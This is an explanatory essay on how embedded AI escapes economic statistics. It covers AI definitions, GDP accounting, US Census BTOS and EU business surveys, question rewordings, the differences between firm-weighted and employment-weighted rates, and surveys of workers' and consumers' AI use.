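# Embedded AI and the Measurement of AI's Economic Footprint

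## What embedded AI is and how it escapes the statistics

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that works inside a product or service people buy or use for some other purpose. Examples include the route planner in a courier's dispatch software and the fraud check behind a card payment. Standalone AI is a product that the user chooses and recognises as AI, such as a chatbot subscription. Most published figures on AI use depend on somebody knowing that AI was involved, whether a manager filling in a survey, a worker answering a poll or an accountant coding an invoice. Often nobody knows when the AI is embedded, so it can be very widely used and hardly appear in the data. This makes its effect on GDP, productivity and consumer welfare uncertain as well.

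An online order for a pair of running shoes can involve AI at several steps. A face-recognition model unlocks the buyer's phone. She types four letters into a search engine, which completes the phrase and ranks the results. The shop's website ranks its shoes and offers her a personal discount. Her bank's software scores the payment for fraud risk before approving it. The shoes are already in a nearby warehouse because forecasting software predicted the demand. A robot carries them to the packing station, and another program sets the order of the delivery van's stops.

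The case is invented, but nearly every step in it appears in official lists of AI applications. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (the international rulebook for GDP), lists personalised recommendations, face recognition and fraud detection. STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), Luxembourg's version of the business survey that all EU countries run, gives warehouse robots, business forecasting and route optimisation as examples. Yet if a pollster asked the buyer that evening whether she had used AI, she would probably say no, and the shop's manager might too.

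### Three routes to the user

Some of the AI in this order came inside purchased software. The shop pays for an inventory system, and the forecasting model came with the licence or a later update. The invoice lists a single product, and the term "AI" need not appear in the product's name or elsewhere on the invoice. Machines can also be sold with AI built in. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for GDP compilers from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, gives the example of a farmer who buys an autonomous tractor. The price covers both the tractor and its AI system, and nobody can practically split it between the two.

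The search engine's completions and rankings reached the buyer through a free platform, as do the recommendations on YouTube or Facebook. Users of these platforms get no invoice at all, so spending records cannot show their use of AI, even in principle.

The courier's route planner and the bank's fraud model are part of a supplier's operations. The shop buys delivery and has no copy of the routing software. If its manager tells a survey that the shop does not use AI for routing, the answer is correct, because the user is the courier. Whether AI is embedded therefore depends on whose view is taken, since the courier's engineers know the route planner is AI but its customers see only a delivery service. A perfect survey would record the use once, at the courier, even though the shop or its customer might get the benefit of cheaper or quicker delivery.

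STATEC's questionnaire asks how the firm acquired its AI, and one of the answers covers ready-made systems, including AI "already incorporated in a purchased item or system". But only firms that first tick at least one of eight AI technologies, such as image recognition or machine learning for data analysis, get this question. A manager who ticks none because they don't know that the inventory system contains a model will never see the question.

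### What counts as AI

Official definitions of AI differ, so knowing what is inside the software would not settle whether it counts as AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) compare several definitions in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. One is the Census Bureau's, from a supplement to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a survey of employers conducted every two weeks that is the main official source on US firms' AI use. It defines AI as computer systems and software that can perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", such as decision-making or speech recognition, and lists types including machine learning, predictive analytics, decision making systems and data analytics.

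The EU survey defines AI by technique, as systems that use technologies such as text mining, computer vision or machine learning to produce, for example, predictions, recommendations or decisions, with varying levels of autonomy. Data analytics has its own section of the form and counts as AI only when machine learning does the analysis. A shop manager who studies weekly sales on a dashboard is arguably using AI by the Census list, but is using business software by the EU definition.

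The courier's route planner is a harder case. Suppose it uses rules and optimisation methods that programmers wrote by hand, and doesn't learn from data. "Decision making systems" in the Census list would seem to cover it, but the EU form's logistics example, route optimisation "based on machine learning", would seem to exclude it. The definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes it, because the OECD's *What is AI?* counts knowledge-based systems, whose rules people supply, as well as machine learning, and mentions planning algorithms. *What is AI?* also states that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software.

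Wording varies within a single agency too. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has had both a short definition of AI, about "making machines intelligent", and a long one. The long one includes website recommender systems and demand forecasting as examples of machine learning, and so of AI, which managers who read only the short one have to work out for themselves. For its 2025–26 BTOS supplement, the bureau defined generative AI as AI that creates text, images or code, and its examples included ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A fraud check does not fit that definition, and respondents who have just read those names may well think of chatbots when they answer questions about AI in general.

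People also have an old habit, often called the AI effect, of no longer calling a technique AI once it becomes routine. The OECD's example is optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text into editable text. People once widely regarded it as AI, and the general public no longer does, although it still relies on textbook AI methods. The AI effect makes embedded AI especially easy to undercount, because survey respondents are least likely to think of the features that have blended most completely into ordinary products. The size of the resulting undercount is unknown. Because people's idea of what counts as AI changes, two surveys with identical wording, five years apart, may not measure the same thing.

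Statisticians know about the difficulty. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides from a symposium of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists "background automation" and the line between algorithms and AI as open questions. It also notes that a definition that keeps up with the technology breaks the time series. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that estimates of the share of US firms using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent. The top figure comes from executives who answered about technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles. Much of that spread probably comes from disagreement over what to count, which would remain even if every respondent knew exactly what their software contained.

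### Adoption and intensity

Those percentages are adoption rates, meaning the share of firms or people that use AI at all in a stated period. In the EU, the rate among businesses rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20.0 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. An adoption rate counts a firm where one employee drafts an occasional email with a chatbot the same as a courier whose every van follows a computed route. It doesn't measure intensity of use, which is the amount of AI used, in hours, tasks, spending or volume.

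Looking only at how many workers use AI can lead people to overestimate its effect. Goldschlag cites a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found in late 2024 that about 27 percent of US workers had used generative AI at work in the past week, with time savings equal to 1.4 percent of total work hours. If all of those savings went to the users, they saved roughly 5 percent of their hours, or two hours in a forty-hour week.

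Adoption rates tend to understate the use of embedded AI. A bank's fraud model may run on every payment without any customer choosing to use it, so intensity of use is very high while reported adoption is close to zero. Because adoption rates mostly reflect AI that people notice, their rise is a poor guide to how much AI the economy uses.

### The accounting behind GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a period, without counting anything twice. One way to reach it is to add up final purchases:

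GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The shoes are a final purchase, part of consumption. The delivery the shop buys from the courier is an intermediate input, something a firm buys and uses up in making what it sells. Its cost is already included in the price of the shoes. The other way to measure GDP is to subtract each firm's intermediate inputs from its output and add up the remainders, called value added. Both methods should give the same total.

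Highfill and colleagues give an AI example. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, then sells a custom program for $100. The $25 licence is an intermediate input, so GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is value added at the AI provider and $75 at the software company. Adding the licence to the $100 sale would count it twice and give $125.

Investment is spending on things that firms use in production for more than a year, such as machines, buildings and long-lived software. When a telephone company pays $100 for a customer service application that contains AI, the BEA records $100 of investment in software, all of which counts in GDP as a final purchase. Much the same technology can be investment in one sale and an intermediate input in another, depending on how long and on what terms the buyer will use it.

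All these amounts are in current money. To find out whether an economy produced more or only charged more, statisticians divide spending by a price deflator, an index of how prices have moved. If spending on a type of software rises from $100 to $110 and prices don't change, real output has grown by 10 percent. But if the software has also improved so much that its price for a given quality has fallen by 10 percent, real output has grown by about 22 percent (110 / 0.9 ≈ 122, compared with 100). The estimate of real growth therefore depends on how well the index captures quality, which is difficult to do for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*, expect that estimates of price trends will have to rely on private data until government agencies collect prices for AI products.

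Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is what remains of real output growth after economists subtract the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share of income. If output grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent with a weight of 0.6, and capital by 3 percent with a weight of 0.4, the inputs account for 1.8 points and TFP growth is 1.2. For single industries, economists also subtract purchased inputs. A courier that delivers more parcels with the same drivers, vans and software will tend to raise TFP, but so will one that has found a better depot, and the two cannot be told apart from TFP alone.

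### Three problems that need separate answers

People who complain that the statistics miss AI may mean any of three things.

One is unreported use. The shop's manager answers "no" when asked about using AI, although the inventory software forecasts demand with a learned model. Goldschlag makes the same point about workers, who may not realise that their specialised software contains AI. Unreported use makes measured adoption rates too low and distorts any study that compares AI users with non-users, because some users are counted as non-users. It doesn't affect GDP, since the BEA can count a software sale without knowing that the software contains AI.

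Other value is counted in GDP but nobody attributes it to AI, so the total can be right while AI's share of it is unknown. The telephone company's $100 application is counted in full as software. The BEA's detailed tables separate three types of powered saw blade for woodworking but, as Highfill and colleagues note, have no product category for AI alone. The gains from using AI are even harder to find. In the code generator example, any time the tool saves should show up in the software company's profit, mixed with everything else that affects profit.

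Some value also falls outside GDP. GDP can still count a free search engine's output, because, as the United Nations chapter explains, advertisers pay the platform and recover the cost in the prices of what they sell. A little of what a buyer paid for her shoes may have funded the search that found them. But this argument doesn't cover the benefit to the user. If better search completions save her a minute a day and advertisers pay no more than before, GDP does not change. Economists call the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it consumer surplus, and GDP excludes it for bread as much as for search. This is more a limit on what GDP is meant to measure than a mistake in it. The limit matters more for free products, because they have no price to serve as even a minimum estimate of their worth to the user.

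Quality improvements fall between the last two problems. When the AI inside a subscription gets better and the price stays the same, GDP includes the spending, but real GDP doesn't reflect the improvement unless the deflator is adjusted for quality.

Fixing one of these measurement problems does little for the others. If every firm reported its embedded AI perfectly, measured adoption rates would jump, but economists would still not know how much of the courier's profit came from routing. If statistical offices followed the draft chapter and reported AI as a separate item within software, they would relabel part of GDP without changing the total. They would still miss the tractor, because the draft counts equipment that contains AI as equipment. Good estimates of what people would pay to keep their search engine would improve measures of consumer welfare, but they wouldn't show how many couriers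 use routing models. Some of that value would also not come from AI, since people found search useful long before machine learning ranked the results.

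## Surveys of firms

Most claims about how many American businesses use AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Each year the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million employers and splits it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business in the sample gets the survey every twelve weeks. The sample covers nearly all private employers outside farming, and the bureau picks the same share of businesses from each state and sector (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Large firms are no more likely to be selected than small ones. About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, according to a Federal Reserve note (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026), so the replies come mostly from small businesses.

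The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't answer it. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), reports a response rate of about 16 percent between September 2023 and February 2024. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by much the same team (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), reports a rate of around 10 percent in the winter of 2025–26, or about 117,000 replies over twelve weeks. The bureau gives extra weight to replies from the states, sectors and size classes that answered least, but it doesn't adjust for firms' interest in AI. If 20 percent of firms use AI, and 12 percent of those users answer the survey but only 9.5 percent of other firms do, the response rate is 10 percent and the survey reports that 24 percent of firms use AI. Whether the real survey has a skew like this is unknown. The published margins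 of error don't cover it, because they measure only random sampling error.

The AI question covers the previous two weeks. A firm that used a chatbot on its annual report in March and has not used one since should answer "no" in June. The short window suits embedded AI fairly well, because a fraud-detection model runs every day, but only if the respondent knows the model exists.

Respondents can also tick "do not know", and about 10 to 11 percent did so in late 2025, by Allen's count. The bureau keeps these answers in the denominator, so the published rate is the share of all answers that are "yes". Excluding them would raise a rate of 18 percent to about 20. The Annual Business Survey, an older and slower Census survey, found that 3.2 percent of firms used AI in 2016–18, but that figure excludes "do not know" answers. The comparable BTOS rate for February 2024 is therefore 6.0 percent, rather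 than the published 5.4.

The firms that don't know whether they use AI are also unusually large. Bonney and colleagues found that they had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 at firms that used AI and 19 at firms that did not. Those that didn't know whether they currently used AI but expected to within six months averaged 150. The bureau mostly reaches firms through company email addresses, and interviews before the launch found that some respondents worked in finance or accounting and knew little about their firm's technical plans. The person who opens the email at a large company may not know what each piece of software does, whereas the owner of a five-person business probably would.

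### Unknowing users and significant use

A shop manager who has never heard that the inventory system contains a forecasting model will answer "no" rather than "do not know", so the survey will not record the manager's uncertainty. Counting every "do not know" in late 2025 as a user would have raised the adoption rate from 18 percent to 28 or 29 percent, but would still have missed shops like this one.

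Bonney and colleagues acknowledge that the BTOS estimates may leave out firms whose use of AI is only incidental, as well as "unknowing users of AI", which rely on AI embedded in third-party systems or services. But they say the estimates "arguably reflect more direct and significant use of AI", and that such use matters most for following a technology that might transform the economy.

The word "direct" seems fair. The uses that AI-using firms reported most often in 2023–24 were marketing automation, virtual agents and chatbots, natural language processing, and data or text analytics. For most of these, somebody at the firm probably chose a tool knowing what it was. The original question also referred to producing goods or services, which was meant to exclude small jobs such as drafting emails. Allen suggests that respondents may therefore have taken the question to mean fairly substantial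 use.

The word "significant" is harder to defend. The question sets no minimum, so a three-person design studio that generated one image for a client in the past two weeks can truthfully answer "yes". A retailer whose software decides every week what to reorder, using a model that nobody there has heard of, answers "no", although its business would suffer far more if the AI stopped working. The BTOS misses both incidental and embedded use, but while incidental use is small almost by definition, embedded use may not be. Whether a firm is counted depends largely on whether the respondent knows about the AI.

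The bureau's winter 2023–24 supplement to the BTOS asked firms with no plans to use AI why they had none, and the most common reason was that AI did not apply to their business. That may well be true of a small roofing contractor, but a firm that used AI without knowing it would give the same reason. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to compare a sample of BTOS answers with a list of the software those firms run and the AI it contains.

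Before the survey began, the bureau's interviewers tested the AI questions in the summer of 2023. Most people understood the questions and could answer them, but the most common difficulty was deciding what qualifies as AI. In response, the bureau added a link in the online form to a longer definition. Respondents who don't click on it have only the examples in the question to guide them.

### The November 2025 rewording

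From September 2023 the question read, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The examples given were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the adoption rate under this wording rose from 3.7 percent in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7 percent in early August 2025. On 17 November 2025 the bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions" and kept the examples. The first adoption rate under the new wording was 17.3 percent.

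A government shutdown had cancelled the three collections just before the change, so the two questions never ran side by side. Real growth can explain only a little of the jump. Allen calculates that the old series had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, and at that pace two months would add half a point to one point. The bureau also launched a second AI supplement on the same day, and the extra questions might have reminded respondents of AI, but the rate stayed near 18 percent after the supplement ended in February 2026. Nearly all of the increase must come from the change in wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes it to firms that used AI in marketing, administration, finance and other work that the old question did not cover.

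The effect varied widely between industries. Of the five large industries Allen examined, professional services had the smallest relative increase in reported use, at 47 percent, from about 23 to 33 percent of firms. In manufacturing, reported use rose by 159 percent, from roughly 5 to 12 percent. This is probably because consultancies sell documents and analysis, so a consultant who used AI to write a report could already say it helped produce a service. A furniture maker that used AI for its catalogue and bookkeeping, but not on the workshop floor, had to answer "no" until the question changed.

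The old BTOS wording excluded AI used for catalogues and bookkeeping because of the department that work belongs to, though it can matter as much to a firm as work on the workshop floor. This weakens the defence that the BTOS captures significant use. The new wording removed that restriction, but it did not help the survey count firms that use AI without knowing it, since neither version mentions AI that comes inside purchased software.

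### Functions and workers in the 2026 supplement

The second supplement ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and asked about 15 business functions one by one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one of them. The share was between 50 and 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer.

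AI-using firms most often reported using AI in sales and marketing (52 percent), followed by strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the functions where firms were least likely to report AI, although one would expect to find demand forecasting, warehouse robots and route planning there. Perhaps few firms have such systems, which is quite possible since most are tiny businesses. Or many may have them inside software and delivery services that they don't think of as AI. The supplement's data can't settle which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to the low figure for retailers. About 14 percent of them reported using AI in the spring of 2026, compared with 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

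The supplement also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and they did in 23 percent of firms, compared with the 18 percent of firms that reported using AI in a business function. If both questions cover the same period, at least 5 percent of firms had workers using AI but did not report using it in a business function. The true share is larger, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that some firms use AI that their workers don't use in their tasks. Its summary doesn't include how common either case is.

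When workers use AI and the firm reports none, the tool is probably often an ordinary chatbot. Writing and editing was the most common task for generative AI, at 85 percent, ahead of searching for information at 50 percent and analysing documents at 47 percent. Surveys of firms can therefore miss standalone AI as well, because the employer doesn't count it as the firm's, even though the employee knows it is AI. The opposite case, in which a firm reports AI in a function but none in its workers' tasks, looks more like embedded AI. Software that prices products or screens payments may need no worker to operate it, so a firm that knows the software uses AI can answer this way. So can a firm whose only AI is a customer service chatbot on its website.

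### "Super Intelligence"

In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump gave AI a new official name, "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers federal agencies' reports, websites and public communications. It keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence for the new term, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

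The BTOS question changed with the collection that began on 19 October. It now asks about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that the earlier name was artificial intelligence, and still covers every business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The bureau cites the order as the reason for the change. It has also proposed repeating the AI supplement with minor adjustments and adding a question about business uncertainty (*Census Bureau seeks public input on expanded business survey*).

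Willison's comparison also shows that the examples have changed since November 2025. The October question lists applications, including "SI-powered forecasting or pricing" and computer vision for quality control, instead of techniques such as machine learning. This could raise or lower the reported use of embedded AI. A shop manager who has never thought about machine learning might recognise the forecasting in the inventory system. But "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, and a manager who takes the word literally is unlikely to apply it to a program that reorders stock.

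So far the effect on the adoption rate looks small. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the share of employers using AI as 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old term, which covered the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The next two readings were 24.2 percent and 25.0 percent, the second for the two weeks to 1 November, the latest available. Because each panel is surveyed every twelve weeks, a better comparison is with late July and early August, when the same two panels answered the earlier wording and the readings were 21.8 and 22.4 percent. Reported use therefore kept rising in both panels. The share of businesses that answered "do not know" rose after the change, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Firms that switched to that answer from "no"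 would not change the adoption rate, while any that switched from "yes" would lower it.

### One question or eight technologies

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the EU's survey across 32 countries. The survey's questions cover eight AI technologies by name, and a firm that uses any of them for any business purpose counts as an AI user. Questions about what the AI is for come afterward.

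For two years this made Europe look well ahead. About 20 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, when the BTOS figure was still under 10 percent for most of the year. But surveys of workers found that Americans were more likely than Europeans to use AI in their jobs. The St. Louis Fed economists traced the contradiction to the phrase about producing goods or services. Only about 21 percent of AI-using firms in the EU use it in production processes, while 35 percent use it for marketing and sales and 31 percent to organise business processes. If the comparison is limited to production, the EU rate drops to about 4 percent, compared with a BTOS rate of about 7 percent in early 2025. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US.

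The economists then estimated what share of US firms would report using AI if asked the European question. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose averages five times the share that use it in production. From this relationship, they projected that 34 percent of US firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025, about the same share as in the Netherlands. When the bureau asked its own broader question that November, 17 percent of firms reported using AI, half the projected share.

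They suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from asking one general question with a few examples instead of going through a list. The BTOS supplements, which list technologies or functions, find higher rates than the core question. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from the BTOS makes little difference. The projection itself may also be too high. The European form lists production as one purpose among several, and a law firm that drafts contracts with AI might tick a different one. The old American form asked only about production, and the same firm could reasonably say that it used AI in producing a service. The American 7 percent would then already include some uses that European firms report under other purposes, and multiplying it by five would count those uses again. If American firms were asked the European question, probably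 between 17 and 34 percent would report using AI, but nobody has yet given the same form to American and European firms.

Earlier American data support the idea that listing specific technologies affects how firms answer. The 2018 Annual Business Survey asked about five technologies, including machine learning, machine vision and automated guided vehicles, and never used the term AI. Just under 6 percent of firms used at least one. The 2019 edition asked about AI by name, defined it, and found the 3.2 percent usage rate mentioned earlier. The periods overlap, so growth cannot explain the difference. As Bonney and colleagues point out, some of it presumably comes from equipment that contains no AI, since a guided vehicle can follow a wire in the floor. But some may come from firms that knew they had voice recognition and did not think of it as AI.

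A list helps with that kind of forgetting, because a manager who knows that the warehouse cameras recognise labels can tick "image recognition" without deciding whether it is AI. It helps much less when the manager doesn't know what the software contains.

### From 18 percent to 78 percent

The Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives, is at the top of the range of 9 to 78 percent that Goldschlag found for 2025. It put AI adoption at about 78 percent in November, when the BTOS estimate was about 18 percent. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) combine the SBU with matching surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia, covering nearly 6,000 executives in all, and report that 69 percent of firms across the four countries use AI. They also note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ more than tenfold.

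The 18 and 78 percent figures are different kinds of average. The BTOS rate is firm-weighted, so each firm counts once. The SBU rate is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its employees, and the result is the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI. An invented economy of 100 firms, ninety with 10 employees each and ten with 210 each, shows how much the weighting can matter.

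| | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total employees | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Firms using AI | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Employees at firms using AI | 140 | 840 | 980 |

The firm-weighted rate is 18 out of 100, or 18 percent. The employment-weighted rate is 980 out of 3,000, or about 33 percent. Only the averaging differs, and the employment-weighted rate is higher because large firms in this example use AI more often, as they do in reality. In Willison's six-survey averages for the autumn of 2026, the BTOS rate was 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent for those with one to four. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 percent of US firms but have 56 percent of the employees.

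The invented numbers are similar to those in the 2026 supplement, in which 18 percent of firms used AI and 32 percent of employees worked at a firm that did.

Weighting by employment cannot by itself raise the BTOS rate to 78 percent. In the invented economy, 2,340 of the 3,000 employees would have to work at AI-using firms. That would take at least 34 of the 100 firms (all ten large ones and 24 small ones), nearly twice the 18 that the BTOS would find. The number could also be much higher, since eight large firms and 66 small ones, 74 in all, employ as many people. The executives must therefore be answering "yes" in cases where BTOS respondents answer "no" or "do not know".

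Employment weighting explains less of the gap between the BTOS and executive surveys than is usually suggested. With the BTOS answers held fixed, employment weights raise the 18 percent rate by 14 points and leave 46 points unexplained. Weighting has a larger effect if one starts from the executives' answers, because it magnifies any disagreement about large firms, though it cannot create that disagreement. Allen, writing three weeks before the bureau released the supplement's results, considers the different samples and units of analysis probably the biggest reason for the gap. The St. Louis Fed economists likewise say that weighting explains much of why executive surveys give higher rates.

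Several things probably explain why the SBU finds more AI use than the BTOS. Executives may know about systems that the person answering the BTOS has never seen, and Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of their own firms. The SBU also counts more kinds of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. When it asked about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the employment-weighted rate was 54 percent, so much of the difference between that and 78 percent comes from firms that reported only other kinds of AI. Some of that may be embedded AI that the BTOS misses, and some may be machinery that a BTOS respondent would not call AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may face pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure. No one has estimated how much each of these factors contributes.

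Weighting better explains a smaller gap, the one between surveys of workers and surveys of firms. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers, found that about 41 percent used generative AI at work in November 2025, compared with the SBU's 54 percent for large language models. The firm-based figure should be higher, because a firm with 210 employees adds all 210 to an employment-weighted rate even if only its marketing team uses a chatbot. Weighting does not explain the jump of November 2025, because the BTOS counted each firm once both before and after the change. It also does not explain why the ranking of Europe and the United States reversed when the comparison was limited to production.

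A high adoption rate among executives' firms is also a poor guide to intensity of use. In the SBU, 35 percent of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29 percent for between one and five hours. Across the four countries, the executives averaged 1.5 hours a week, and 89 percent reported that AI had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years. Hours are a natural measure of chatbot use, but not of the use of a fraud model, which can run without anyone sitting down to use it.

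## Surveys of workers and consumers

Workers know what they do all day better than their managers do, so surveys of workers and consumers might catch AI use that surveys of firms miss. But these surveys depend on people recognising AI when they use it, and a widely quoted American poll suggests that most people often don't.

In late 2024, Gallup and its partner Telescope asked 3,975 US adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. They also asked which of six kinds of product people had used: navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. While 36 percent said they had used an AI-enabled product, 99 percent had used at least one of the six (Gallup 2025).

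At least 63 percent of adults (99 minus 36) therefore used one of these products without reporting any use of AI. Brookings, a think tank, describes the 36 percent as people who realise that these products use AI. But *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones 2025) points out that the poll asked the two questions separately. Someone who said "yes" may have been thinking of ChatGPT, which doesn't belong to any of the six groups. The share who know that their map app uses AI could be lower than 36 percent.

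The poll is weaker evidence of how much AI people use, because Gallup counted anyone who used a listed product as an AI user. A person who opens a streaming service to finish a series may ignore every recommendation. Some people who said "no" may also define AI more narrowly than Gallup does. The Gallup researcher Ellyn Maese, quoted in Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), blames "a lot of confusion" about the line between ordinary computer programs and AI. The confusion is not only the public's, since official definitions also disagree about where that line is.

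Jones also reports that most respondents knew that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer knew that weather apps, maps and streaming services do. An older study, Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, similarly found that many Americans knew of common uses of AI, but fewer could identify all six examples it asked about.

People seem to notice more embedded AI when the question isn't about something they chose to use. Brookings cites a Pew survey in which 57 percent of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, although only 33 percent had ever used a chatbot. At least 24 percent of adults must therefore have had some other kind of AI in mind. *You can stop using AI* (Vargas 2026) describes a British survey in which people were deliberately limiting their use of AI but most thought exposure to it was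 difficult or impossible to avoid, so the same person can truthfully report little use and a lot of exposure.

Even polls about AI that people choose to use can be hard to reconcile. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots, and roughly one in four used them daily. But in polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share who used any AI at least six days a week was 8 percent in March 2026 and 19 percent in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Chatbots are a kind of AI, so Epoch's figures should be at least as high as Pew's daily figure. The frequency questions in the two polls probably differ.

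### Asking what the software does

Researchers can avoid the word "AI" by asking about functions, such as whether a person's email program suggests the rest of a sentence, and deciding afterwards whether each one counts as AI. The buyer of the running shoes could then report that her phone recognised her face and that the search engine completed her phrase, but not the fraud check or the courier's route planner, because she never saw either.

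In 2019, Giering, Fedorets and colleagues asked the same 785 German workers about AI at work in two ways (*Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2021). They first asked whether the workers thought they worked with digital systems that used artificial intelligence or machine learning. Twenty percent said yes, 67 percent said no and 13 percent couldn't say. The researchers then asked, without mentioning AI, how often the workers used systems that automatically performed any of four functions. Forty-five percent reported using such a system every week, and 37 percent every day.

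| What the system does automatically | Use it daily | Use it at least weekly | Never use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises and processes speech | 15% | 18% | 70% |
| Recognises and processes images or video | 17% | 23% | 64% |
| Recognises and processes text, handwriting or numbers | 27% | 33% | 57% |
| Answers questions about specialist knowledge | 23% | 28% | 59% |

Because the same people answered both questions, differences between samples can't explain the gap. Even if everyone who said "yes" or "can't say" to the AI question also used one of the functions weekly, they would account for only 33 of the 45 percentage points. At least 12 percent of workers therefore said they did not work with AI but used one of the functions every week.

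Those people may not all have been using AI. Giering and colleagues warn that they described the functions broadly. A barcode scanner processes numbers automatically, and a searchable manual might seem to answer specialist questions, but neither needs AI. Speech and image recognition are harder to do without it. If only those two functions counted, the share of weekly users would be between 23 and 41 percent, depending on how many people used both. The low end is only slightly above the 20 percent who said they worked with AI.

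However, text recognition was the most common of the four functions, and the OECD uses it as an example of a technique that people stopped calling AI once it became routine. Giering and colleagues say their function questions may also miss some AI, because workers don't notice everything their software does. Their sample was small, and they present the results as a first indication. The study is good evidence that question wording can more than double the reported rate, but it doesn't establish that 45 percent of German workers used AI.

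### Generative AI at work

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) has tracked American workers' use of generative AI since August 2024. It surveys about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online every quarter and takes many of its questions from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Its respondents come from a commercial panel that people sign up for online, so they are not a random sample. The researchers set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weight the answers to match the government's figures.

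People who join online panels might still be unusually keen on AI. However, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RPS closely matches government surveys on several measures that its sampling did not target, including hours worked and earnings. The RPS estimate of ChatGPT use was also close to that of a survey that selected home addresses at random and included people without internet access. These results make a large bias in the figures for generative AI less likely, but the comparisons don't cover other kinds of AI.

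The RPS asks workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who said yes reached 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. In the same quarter, 39.2 percent had used it for work in the previous week, and workers spent 6.3 percent of all work hours using it (The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*). Allen put daily use at 12 percent of workers in November 2025, less than a third of those who used generative AI for work at all.

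The survey measures time savings by asking people who used generative AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They choose a range, from less than one hour to more than four. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a companion series by the same economists, uses the answers to estimate that workers saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. These estimates rely on workers' own guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody checks the guesses against the workers' output.

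The time savings give little support to the conclusion of the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog that existing users are using the technology more heavily. The late-2024 figures implied that users saved roughly 5 percent of their hours, and the same calculation for the second quarter of 2026 gives about 5.5 percent. Most of the growth in time saved therefore came from an increase in the number of users.

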